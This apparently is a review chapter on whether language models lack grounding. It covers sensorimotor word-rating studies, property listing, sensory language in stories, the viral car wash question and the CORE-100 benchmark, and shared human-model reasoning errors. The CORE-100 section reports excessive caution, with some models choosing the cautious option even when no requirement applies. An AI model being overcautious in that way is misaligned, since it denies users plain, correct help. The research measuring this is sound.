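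In matching colours to words, colour-blind men appear to resemble men with normal vision more closely than GPT-3.5 does. Stanford University (2025) describes experiments in which Guilbeault and his collaborators asked more than 500 men with normal vision and over 150 colour-blind men to pick, from a dozen colours, the ones that best and worst fitted various words. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 more than 100 times. The two groups of men gave very similar answers. GPT-3.5 answered consistently, but its choices differed considerably from those of both groups. Most colour-blind people still see many colours, so we can't infer from this finding how having no colour vision at all would affect the answers.

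### Ratings of sensation and movement

Colour is one property among many, and it may be unusually easy to recover from text. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding...*, compared human and model ratings of about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two published collections, the Glasgow Norms, with 829 raters, and the Lancaster Norms, with 3,500. They cover 18 dimensions:

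- seven that Xu and colleagues call non-sensorimotor, including how pleasant a word is, how exciting, and how easy to imagine;
- six sensory ones, which ask how far people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or interoception;
- five motor ones, which ask how far people experience it through actions of the head, mouth, hands and arms, torso, or feet and legs.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini each rated the same words four times under closely matching instructions. For each dimension, Xu and colleagues computed the rank correlation between a model's ratings and one person's, where 1 means the two put the words in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. They did the same for pairs of people, then tested whether models agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Four models and seven non-sensorimotor dimensions give 28 such comparisons.

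| Dimensions | Comparisons where the model was no less similar | GPT-4 alone | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

"No less similar" means the test found no shortfall. This standard is lenient where people disagree with one another, because a model that outputs something like the average rating can agree with a person more closely than another person does. GPT-4 agreed with people more closely than they agreed with one another for vision, touch, and actions of the hand and arm.

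A model could get each dimension roughly right and still relate words to one another differently from people. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. To capture this, Xu and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They treated a word's ratings within one domain as a list of coordinates and computed the distance between every two words. If r_ik is the rating of word i on dimension k, the distance between words i and j is

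d(i, j) = √( Σ_k (r_ik − r_jk)² )

The result is a table of distances for each model and each person. Correlating a model's table with a person's measures whether the same words are close together in both.

On this measure, the two OpenAI models' correlation with people was about 0.02 lower in the sensory domain than in the non-sensorimotor domain, and about 0.21 lower in the motor domain. For the two Google models, it was about 0.23 lower in both the sensory and motor domains. Both companies' models were therefore weaker in the motor domain, but the size of the sensory weakness depended on the model. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement, or that knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. Their data can't separate these explanations.

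They also asked whether visual training helps. They class GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images and text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained on text alone. For each dimension, they measured how much closer GPT-4 was to people than GPT-3.5 was, and did the same for Gemini and PaLM. The gains were larger on dimensions that human raters associate more strongly with vision. The strength of this association accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in gains for the OpenAI pair and 26 per cent for the Google pair.

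However, the two models in each pair also differ in ways that their developers have not fully disclosed, so image training may not be what improved the ratings. Taste ratings improved too, although taste is unrelated to vision in human ratings (a correlation of 0.01) and pictures contain no flavours. GPT-3.5 fell short of human agreement on taste by 2.79 standard deviations, and GPT-4 by only 0.05. Something other than pictures probably produced most of that gain. It could also have improved the visual ratings, so measuring the effect of image training requires models that are otherwise matched.

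### Correcting the ratings without adding a sense

A follow-up experiment brought a model's sensory ratings much closer to people's without giving it any new contact with the world. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. One version was trained on English words with sensory and motor ratings, another on Dutch words with sensory ratings only, and a third on sensory information in a question-and-answer format. The researchers then had every version rate words and compared each version's table of distances with people's.

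| Version | Match with people, English words |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.192 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | 0.577 |
| Trained on English ratings | 0.724 |

The correction spread beyond its training data, carrying over from English to Dutch and from Dutch to English. The version trained on Dutch sensory ratings also improved on motor dimensions, from 0.105 to 0.345, although it was trained on no motor ratings. But the correction hardly spread from one kind of task to another. The version trained on questions and answers came no closer to people's ratings of individual words than the original model.

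Fine-tuning also changed which words the model got wrong. Wu and colleagues scored each word by how close the model's ratings were to people's. The scores before and after training on English ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.047), so a word that the original model rated badly was about as likely as any other to be among the worst afterwards. For the version trained on questions and answers, the correlation with the original was 0.656, so words that the original rated badly tended to be rated badly again.

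This experiment weakens the case for using ratings to test grounding. Human ratings of 2,358 English words were enough to close much of the gap, and a model can learn such ratings without connecting "rose" to any smell. The original GPT-4o-mini's results also count against the idea that visual training improves visual ratings. The model accepts images, but vision was its worst dimension, where its ratings of English words had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

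### Listing properties without being asked about them

A rating task names the dimension, such as smell or emotion, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify which dimensions are relevant to a word. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) used an open-ended task instead. They asked 21 language models for four properties, situations or associations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice". They then used a language model, checked against human coders, to sort the answers into sensorimotor content, internal states and emotions, social content, and verbal associations. For each noun, they compared the share of answers in each category with the share in an earlier experiment on people.

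The best model's shares correlated with people's at about 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at an estimated 0.97. In a second experiment, which used 236 other abstract words, five properties per word and different categories, the corresponding figures were about 0.33 and 0.91. Larger models did no better than smaller ones in the first experiment. All the models gave more verbal associations than people did, and fewer internal states and emotions. They mentioned sensation and movement about as often as people overall, but often for different words.

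The human figure is hard to match because averaging over a group smooths out individual quirks, and ten runs of one model are not a group. But random variation can't be the main explanation for the gap between models and people, because Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. All three accept images, so whatever image training they had did not bring their lists close to people's.

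Chlapanis and colleagues then had the same 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 stated dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 for people, and larger models did better.

| Task | Best model with people | People with people |
|---|---|---|
| List four properties of an abstract noun | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties of an abstract word | 0.33 | 0.91 |
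| Rate a noun on stated dimensions | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The models seem to have much of the information but use it only when asked for it. Chlapanis and colleagues found evidence for this inside two small models, Gemma 3 4B and 12B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features, some of them interpretable. For most dimensions, they found a feature whose activity correlated with human ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, even while the model was reading a prompt that asked for properties. When they strengthened a feature tied to internal states, Gemma 3 4B listed more internal states.

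The tasks used different words, so the comparison between them isn't fully controlled. Nouns that differ widely in how colourful or emotional they are will produce higher correlations than a set of similar abstract nouns, even if the model is equally good at both. A better experiment would have people and models rate the same words and list their properties. Still, the gap between 0.37 and 0.76 is large, and the features inside the Gemma models are separate evidence for the same conclusion.

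Similarly, people born blind name a banana's colour correctly but don't sort by it. In blind people, missing vision is a reasonable explanation, because sighted people do use colour. For the models, it is harder to tell whether the cause is missing experience or the way they learned to answer. Either way, models should do well on questions that name the relevant property and worse on questions where they have to supply it themselves, so testing them only with direct questions would miss the failure.

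### Sensory language in stories

Stories also test unprompted use, because the writer chooses how much to say about sights, sounds and bodies. In *The Zero Body Problem*, Hicke, Hamilton and Mimno (2025) collected one human story and one story from each of 19 models for each of 1,000 Reddit story prompts. They scored every story on twelve scales: the six senses and five body parts rated in the Lancaster Norms, plus concreteness. They calculated the scores from published ratings of the words in each story, giving rare words more weight.

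Every model differed significantly from the human writers on at least ten of the twelve scales, although the differences were small relative to the average scores. Llama, OLMo, Phi and Qwen models used less sensory language than people on nearly every scale, while Gemini models used more on most. For the same prompt, a Gemini story opened with a warm, chipped mug and rain against the window, and a Phi story opened with a narrator's knack for noticing peculiarities. Gemini models have no body either, which suggests that lacking one does not by itself make a writer neglect the senses. The measure is limited because it also counts figurative words as sensory, like the "tremor in my soul" in the Gemini story.

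To test whether the models had failed to learn what sensory language is, Hicke and colleagues trained simple regressions to predict a story's sensory scores from the internal activity of five mostly older and smaller models. The regressions explained between 30 and 60 per cent of the variation for most scales, though they explained up to 85 per cent for concreteness and at most 17 per cent for the torso. So even GPT-2 and models of similar size represent much of what makes a passage sensory.

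Post-training is a rival explanation for models' underuse of sensory language. Hicke and colleagues examined 44,848 pairs of chatbot replies published by Anthropic, in which people had marked the reply they preferred. The rejected replies used significantly more sensory language on eight of the twelve scales. In most Llama, Phi and Qwen models, the kinds of sensory language most overrepresented in the rejected replies were also the kinds the model underused most, with a correlation of 0.92 for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on such preferences could therefore make a model's stories less sensory without removing any of its knowledge. The evidence is only correlational, because Hicke and colleagues did not train a model with and without these preferences. The correlation was also reversed for Gemini models.

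The preferred replies used more interoceptive language than the rejected ones. If other companies' preference data are similar, post-training on such data doesn't easily explain why the models in the property-listing experiments mentioned so few internal states, so the models' lack of bodily states such as hunger and fatigue remains a possible cause.

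## The car wash question: a practical requirement left unstated

In February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin asked four chat assistants, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home.

If missing experience causes errors anywhere, it should cause them in the car wash question. The answer depends on the car being at the car wash, which anyone who has used one knows but people hardly ever write down. The model also has to supply this fact itself, just as it had to supply the properties of abstract nouns when Chlapanis and colleagues asked for them.

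### The 53-model test and the poll

Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, a company that provides access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single attempt, 11 chose to drive. Over ten attempts each, five (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models) chose to drive every time, 15 sometimes did, and 33 never did.

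Most of the wrong answers recommended a short walk because it saves fuel. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking even though its answer mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash. Some right answers were no better reasoned. Perplexity's Sonar Pro recommended driving, but its stated reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive.

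Wunderlich also had the polling company Rapidata put the same forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5 per cent said drive. Only seven of the models did better over ten attempts. If the poll is sound, more than a quarter of people make this mistake even though they have bodies and many of them own cars.

There are reasons to doubt it. Rapidata reaches people through phone apps that let them do a short task instead of watching an advert, according to VentureBeat's *Rapidata emerges to shorten AI model development cycles from months to days*, so they have little reason to think hard. One commenter in felix089's discussion thread *"Car Wash" test with 53 models* objected that the poll neither screened out careless answers nor asked for reasons. However, Rapidata says it vets new respondents with questions whose answers it already knows. Carelessness would also have to be very common to explain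 the whole result. If everyone who read the question said drive, 57 per cent of respondents would have to have tapped at random to produce 28.5 per cent wrong answers. Probably some people who read the question did say walk, but we can't tell from the poll how many.

### Varying the distance

A right answer doesn't tell us whether the model took the car into account. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, therefore varied the distance and watched how the preference changed. They used seven open-weight models, which let them read off the probability of each answer directly, before the model had written anything. Their score at distance d is

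s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

A positive score favours walking. They computed it at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for a trip to the car wash and once for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is sensible if the shop is near. Driving to the car wash is right at every distance. So if the requirement governed the answer, the car wash curve would be flat and below zero, whatever the coffee curve did. If the requirement were only one influence among others, the car wash curve would have the same shape as the coffee curve and sit lower by some roughly constant amount δ:

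s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

All seven models fitted the second equation. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the coffee score was 8.4 and the car wash score was 4.9, which mean odds in favour of walking of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1. The model switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The correlation between its two curves was 0.96. Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with trips to fill the tank and to replace a flat tyre, and the correlation was at least 0.80 for every model on every errand.

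Only GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving on all six phrasings of the car wash question. Its preference still varied with distance, much as it did for coffee (the correlation was 0.92). But it leaned only weakly towards walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, so a modest effect from the requirement was enough to make it favour driving. The success was also fragile, since the same model chose to drive in only one of ten attempts in Wunderlich's test, where models gave reasons with their answers.

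A flat curve is a demanding standard. A model could choose driving at every distance and still be slightly less certain at 10 metres than at 10 kilometres, and people might be too. Li and colleagues didn't run the sweep on people, so we can't tell whether the sloping curve is peculiar to models. But the sweep does show that six of the seven models fail on short trips because their preference for walking is larger than the effect of the requirement.

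### Pairing each question with its opposite

Many commercial models don't reveal their probabilities, so Li and colleagues also built a test that needs only answers. CORE-100 has 100 pairs of questions. In one version of each question an unstated requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. Changing "couch" to "lamp", for instance, means the object no longer has to go by vehicle. Let p_A be how often a model chooses the option that meets the requirement when the requirement is active, and p_R how often it chooses that same option when the requirement has been removed. Selectivity is the difference:

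S = p_A − p_R

GPT-5.4 chose the option that meets the requirement 92 per cent of the time when that option was needed and 31 per cent of the time when it wasn't, so S = 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. Human raters scored 0.867.

| Respondent | p_A | p_R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |
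| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Imaginary model that always takes the cautious option | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The last row shows why the questions are paired. A model that recommends driving everywhere would get full marks on a test made only of questions like the car wash one, but it would also recommend driving to someone who only wants to buy a gift card there. Claude Opus 4.6 came first of ten models when Li and colleagues counted only the questions with an active requirement, and fourth when they counted both versions. In 19 of the 100 pairs, it usually chose the cautious option for both versions.

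The human score is somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues kept only scenarios on which at least four of five raters agreed. They seem to have excluded the car wash scenario, since its identifier from their earlier benchmark appears in a list of 15 candidates that failed validation even after a rewrite. The list doesn't record whether the raters disagreed about the answer or disliked the wording.

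### Where the errors concentrate

Li and colleagues sorted the scenarios by the type of requirement and pooled the ten models. The examples in the table illustrate the types.

| Requirement | Example | p_A | p_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: an object must be at the destination | The car at the car wash | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| Capability: the means must be able to do the job | A sofa is too heavy to carry on foot | 0.92 | 0.21 |
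| Validity: a precondition must hold | The tyres must not be flat before a drive | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Scope: the place must offer the service | A petrol station may not repair tyres | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Procedure: a step or opening time must be met | The shop must be open | 1.00 | 0.28 |

Excessive caution was about equally common for every type of requirement, but models missed requirements mostly when an object had to be physically present. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the average model recommended driving only 46 per cent of the time. Eight of the ten models did worst on presence requirements, and the other two missed almost no requirements of any type. This breakdown was exploratory and rests on 16 presence scenarios, but the earlier benchmark, which had 14 models and different wording, gave a similar result, with models averaging 61.5 per cent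 on presence and between 82 and 93 per cent on the other types.

The car wash error generalises to a fairly specific kind of question. A model that makes it is likely to have trouble with questions about tyres and other things that have to be brought on the trip, but to handle questions about shop opening hours well.

### Missing experience, a strong cue or an unclear question

The concentration on presence is the result that most supports grounding. People often move objects around and find that they have left something behind, so someone who imagines the errand may picture herself arriving at the car wash without the car. A model trained mostly on text has no such experience, and writers rarely mention that a person going to a car wash took the car.

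But a lack of bodily experience should also cause trouble with weight, since people learn that a sofa is too heavy to carry partly by trying to lift one. GPT-5.4 got every capability question right but only 47 per cent of the presence questions. If missing experience explains the difference, it must be experience of keeping track of objects rather than bodily experience in general. Alternatively, text may contain more information about heavy sofas than about where cars are.

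A rival explanation is that the words "50 meters away" are a strong cue to recommend walking. The distance sweep and the earlier benchmark both support this. In the benchmark's 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy was 70 per cent with the strong version, 76 per cent with the medium and 84 per cent with the weak. Such cues could also explain part of the models' trouble with presence questions, because in both benchmarks those questions always came with a cue about nearness or speed, whereas some of the other questions had cues about cost or a misleading name.

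The nearness cue probably can't account for all of the failure. Li and colleagues ran another sweep in which a customer had to get a large purchase home over distances from 50 metres to 50 kilometres. Four of the six models chose correctly at every distance, although all six had failed the car wash question. Nearness was a cue in both cases. One difference is that mentioning a large purchase brings its weight to mind, while nothing in the car wash question draws attention to where the car is.

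Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, call the effect of such cues salience bias. They wrote 1,145 impossible requests, such as moving water with a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with numbers that prompt a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, spotted the problem and declined in 54.8 per cent of cases, and eight models did so in fewer than 30 per cent. The more numbers a request contained, the more often models complied. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept requests that a strong model had already failed.

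They also argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to use it. They took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked the models about the physical fact on its own. Over 90 per cent of the new answers were correct. But a model that noticed the problem must already have some knowledge of it, and the experiment doesn't cover the cases that matter more here, where the model never noticed the problem.

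In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times, with the distance set at 100 metres, and it never recommended driving. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself 95 per cent of the time. The follow-up was a leading question, but it gave the model no new facts about cars or car washes. In this case, at least, the model could work out that the car had to be at the car wash, but hadn't done so when first asked.

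Jo's experiment is also the best evidence on whether ambiguity explains the wrong answers. Several people in felix089's thread pointed out that the question never says where the car is, and that a sincere person would hardly ask it unless walking made some sense, perhaps because the car was already at the car wash. To find out which part of a longer prompt produced right answers, Jo had tested a version that said the user was at home and the car was in the driveway. Even then, the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 attempts, so the unclear location can't have been the main problem.

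A misunderstanding about why anyone would ask is harder to rule out. Another commenter found that adding "Hint: trick question" led one small model to recommend driving, though it didn't help Claude Haiku. Some of the people who chose "walk" in the poll may have made the same charitable assumption. But the CORE-100 scenarios had passed a check for agreement among human raters, and the models still missed more than a quarter of the presence requirements.

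The evidence suggests that a short distance pushes models strongly towards answering "walk", while the requirement that an object be present pushes them only weakly the other way unless something draws attention to it. Lack of experience may explain this weak effect, but none of these experiments tests that, because none changes a model's experience while holding the rest of its training fixed.

### Getting the model to mention the car

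If the model can work out the requirement, the right instructions might get it to do so before answering. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order. It recommended driving in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with none when Jo gave it only the role of an expert adviser. It had described the task as something to do with the car in all 17, and as getting the person there in the other three.

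A longer prompt can easily undo the fix. In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 100 out of 100 with the same short instructions. Jo then put the four steps inside the much longer instructions of a commercial interview coach. The model got none of 20 right with one user profile and 6 with another. The long instructions included advice such as "Lead with specifics", which Jo thinks made the model commit to an answer before it had reasoned. One reply first recommended walking, then correctly explained that the car had to be at the car wash.

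Jo never tried a version of the question where walking was right, so the instructions might have encouraged driving in general. Li and colleagues checked for this by using three prompts to tell four models to think step by step, list necessary conditions, or break down the goal. Of the 12 combinations of prompt and model, only breaking down the goal with DeepSeek R1 reliably improved selectivity, by 0.04. They also used a fourth prompt, telling models to imagine that the most prominent object or place was missing. This made DeepSeek R1 so cautious that its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, while its accuracy on questions with an active requirement hardly changed.

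GPT-5.4's results are the most puzzling. Nearly all its missed requirements concerned presence, so asking it to list the necessary conditions should have helped, but this raised p_A by only 0.004. When Li and colleagues stated the requirement in the question instead, accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.97. The model seems able to use the fact but doesn't produce it, as we'd expect if the fact were missing from its representation of an errand. The answer format may also explain the result. The test asked for the answer on the first line, so if the model did no hidden reasoning first, it listed the conditions only after choosing, and Jo found that listing them in that order removes the benefit.

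Reasoning before answering can make a large difference even without special instructions. In Wunderlich's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 recommended driving in 8 of 10 attempts, while the non-reasoning version never did. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think it means*, attributes the failures mostly to smaller models and to models with "thinking" switched off.

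### Models that also take images

Many of the models that failed accept images as well as text, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which never recommended driving in Wunderlich's ten attempts. All five models that were right every time also accept images, so this ability evidently doesn't separate the models that succeed from those that fail.

At least six of the ten models in CORE-100 take images, and their accuracy on presence questions varied widely: 28 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, 47 for GPT-5.4, 69 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 96 for Kimi K2.5, and 100 for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three models that take only text scored 48 per cent (GPT-OSS-120B), 60 (Qwen3-32B) and 85 (DeepSeek R1). DeepSeek R1 did better than three of the models that take images. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta trained on text and images together, came last.

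The distance sweep included Qwen3.5-27B, which takes images, and Qwen3-32B, which takes only text. Both preferred walking on all six phrasings of the car wash question, and the requirement lowered the score by 2.4 in Qwen3.5-27B and by 2.9 in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3.5-27B scored 78 per cent on presence questions in the earlier benchmark, against 54 per cent for Qwen3-32B, but it belongs to a later generation and its other training also changed.

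GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout were both trained on images and still failed, so image training isn't enough to prevent the error. This is despite the fact that photographs of car washes usually include cars, which might have made pictures more helpful for this requirement than for most. Image training might still make the error less common, but only a comparison of models that are otherwise alike could show that.

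### After the question became famous

Developers collect training text from the web, where the car wash question and its answer are now easy to find. Marina Danilevsky, another of the scientists quoted by IBM, expects that models will no longer get the question wrong if people try it today, because "It's been learned". The five models that were always right in February are unlikely to have learned the answer from the web, since Wunderlich published the results only four days after Kévin's post.

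Later successes are harder to interpret. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered a version that offered a choice between walking and taking "my car", and all six chose the car. The new wording may have helped by mentioning the car again, and Sonar Pro's answer cited the viral test and named models that pass it.

The famous question is no longer a sufficient test, as GPT-5.4 shows. It answered Opper's version correctly, yet in July 2026 it missed the requirement in more than half of its attempts at the CORE-100 presence questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never missed it on those questions, although both were still too cautious in 17 to 19 per cent of pairs. At least two models had therefore overcome the error on unfamiliar examples by then. These tests all predate the leading models of late 2026. For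 those models, a correct answer about the car wash is weak evidence that they notice unstated requirements. A better test would use pairs of new errands, with an object that must be brought in one version and can be left at home in the other.

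## Everyday reasoning errors that people and models share

More than a quarter of the people polled about the car wash said they would walk, though some may not have been paying attention. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) studied human errors of this kind more carefully by giving 142 people and 46 language models the same short written problems about objects, actions and directions. People got many of the problems wrong, and models tended to have trouble with the same ones.

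### Soup on the table

In one problem, the soup is on the table and someone called Ali turns on the stove. Participants chose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. "Colder" is the better answer because the stove can't heat soup that is on the table, but people and models often chose "warmer". Both did well when the soup was on the stove. People also did well when they had to work out where the soup had been. When told that Ali turned on the stove and the soup got colder, they correctly answered that it had been on the table.

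In another problem, Chicago is north of Ali, who then turns around. Chicago is still to the north. People got this right more often than when a painting replaced Chicago, even though the answer is the same. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that a city brings to mind fixed compass directions, while a painting brings to mind a room, where people seldom think about north and south.

Human accuracy averaged 0.71, where guessing would give 0.5. Studdiford and Lupyan scored models with downloadable parameters by log p(right) − log p(wrong), the same kind of score as in the car wash distance sweep. A negative score means the model gave the wrong option a higher probability. The table shows eight of the eleven categories, with scores for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the model that matched people best.

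| Category | People's accuracy | Gemma 4 12B's score |
|---|---|---|
| An action changes an object's state | 0.92 | 15.69 |
| An action changes an object's position | 0.88 | 12.02 |
| An action leaves an object's state alone | 0.79 | 2.67 |
| Left, right, front or behind, with distant landmarks | 0.75 | 4.51 |
| An action leaves an object's position alone | 0.70 | −0.98 |
| Left, right, front or behind, with nearby things | 0.67 | 1.29 |
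| Compass directions, with distant landmarks | 0.64 | −2.45 |
| Compass directions, with nearby things | 0.58 | −7.31 |

Studdiford and Lupyan asked the problems in every category both forwards (what happens next?) and backwards (what was the cause?), giving 22 groups of problems. Across these groups, the correlation between people's accuracy and Gemma's score was 0.89. People and Gemma matched less closely on individual problems within a group. Even so, in 15 of the 22 groups Gemma predicted a participant's answers about as well as the other participants did.

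People tended to repeat their errors, so carelessness doesn't explain them. When participants in a second set got a problem wrong, they saw it again later in the session. The correlation between accuracy on the first and second showings was 0.60. Differences in ability would produce some correlation on their own, but a further analysis that allowed for these differences and for the difficulty of each problem found that a first error raised the odds of a second by a factor of 3.84. Participants also wrote justifications for their wrong answers. There is no sign that chatbots were posing as participants, since no separate cluster of respondents resembled the models unusually closely.

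### Experience and the written question

People and text-only models had trouble with the same categories, even though nearly everyone has felt food cool on a table and has turned around in a room. If that experience protected people from errors, they should have done well here and text-only models should have done badly. Gemma 4 takes images, so its match with people isn't evidence about text-only models. But 33 of the 42 models with downloadable parameters take only text, and the pattern also appears in the average of all 42. Two of the six models that matched people best, Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B, are text-only.

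People and Gemma 4 both did better with left, right, front and behind than with compass directions. This is the one result in the table that looks like an effect of having a body, because people learn the first four by moving and compass directions largely through language. But Gemma 4 has no body, so the advantage doesn't require one.

The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (0.90) and GPT-5.2 (0.87), resembled people less and avoided many of the mistakes that people made. The match is probably weaker partly because accurate models make few errors to compare, and because Studdiford and Lupyan could score these two only as right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote longer chains of reasoning on the problems that people found harder. But it takes only text, so a system without senses can avoid errors that people with bodies make repeatedly.

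All this evidence comes from written questions. People might make almost no errors if they stood in front of a painting, turned around and pointed to where it was. Having a body could therefore prevent errors in action without preventing them in answers to written questions.

The written format also makes it unclear whether these are errors of physical reasoning. Storytellers seldom mention a stove unless it matters, so a reader may reasonably assume someone is heating the soup. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that the problems are somewhat ambiguous, and they asked only for the more likely answer. In a follow-up, they changed only the food. When coffee was on the table, 79 per cent of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1 per cent did when it was stew. People heat stew on stoves more often than coffee, so knowledge of kitchens may have caused this error. Gemma 4's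 answers to these follow-up problems varied even more with the wording, and their correlation with people's accuracy was 0.40. A model could have learned the link between stew and stoves from text, as would be expected if text carries traces of perception.

### Switching off parts of the model

Studdiford and Lupyan call this kind of reasoning pattern matching, meaning that the answer depends on the whole content of a problem and not just on its structure. To look for evidence of it inside the models, they examined attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and changed each problem in two ways. Replacing the painting with a mountain changes the content but not the answer, while replacing north with south changes both the structure and the answer.

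For each head, they ran the model on the original problem but substituted the activity that the head had shown on the changed one. The effect is

Δ = score(original) − score(original with the substituted activity)

A head is content-sensitive if the change from painting to mountain has the larger effect, and structure-sensitive if the change from north to south does. Studdiford and Lupyan then switched off increasing numbers of each kind. Switching off even a few of the most content-sensitive heads sharply reduced Gemma 4's resemblance to people. Switching off structure-sensitive heads reduced it less than switching off heads at random. The result held across the 15 models that matched people best.

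This is reasonable evidence that the models' human-like errors come from their sensitivity to content. However, switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy, so general damage may explain some of the lost resemblance to human errors. These heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects more of the later processing, while the randomly chosen heads came from anywhere else in the model. The experiment also doesn't show whether people's errors have the same cause, because it can't be repeated on people.

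### Shared errors in explanations and school tests

Models and people also find the same problems hard when they have to explain an event. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people and eight models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose which of two events better explained what happened in between. In one story, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. Alec's phone ringing during a performance explains this better than Alec jumping up in front of everyone.

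People got 78.8 per cent right. Across the 160 stories, the share of models that were right correlated with the share of people who were right at 0.668, after allowing for the length of the text. People scored 82.5 per cent on the stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8 per cent, close to chance, on those it got wrong. If the same misconception had drawn people and models to the wrong answer, people should have scored well below 50 per cent, so many of these stories may support either explanation. The correlation is good evidence that people and models find the same stories hard, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistakes.

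Questions with several wrong options can show whether models make the same errors as people. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025), in *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, collected 3,202 four-option school questions, each with answers from at least 50 students. When a Qwen model chose a wrong option, it was the students' most common wrong option 52 to 59 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 33 per cent for a random choice among the three wrong options. Even the model with half a billion parameters reached 52 per cent.

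The models were worse at matching how students divided among the wrong options, with a correlation of only 0.28 to 0.37 between a model's probabilities for the options and the students' choices. Teachers write wrong options to tempt anyone who half understands the subject, which could explain the shared errors even if models and students reason differently. School questions about biology or reading comprehension also depend little on the body, so the result is only indirectly relevant to grounding.

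Models can make the same common errors as people but have a narrower range of errors overall. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared the meanings of people's and models' errors in mathematical solutions. Ten dimensions accounted for 62 per cent of the variation among models' errors and 56 per cent among people's, which suggests that models' errors were modestly less varied. In the grid puzzles that LeGris and colleagues studied, models' errors fell into much the same categories as people's, but the order effects found in people were weaker and less consistent in models.

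### Right definitions, wrong uses

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models misunderstand concepts in ways that no person would. Exams for people can be short, they say, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, each with predictable consequences. For example, a student who believes that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get all her haikus wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

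They put this formally. Let X be everything one could say about a concept, including definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each item as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest possible set of questions S such that, for any f in F_h,

if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

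A person who answers the keystone questions correctly therefore understands the concept, but a model might not, because its interpretation may lie outside F_h. If a model answers all the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong, Mancoridis and colleagues call each of those errors a potemkin, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

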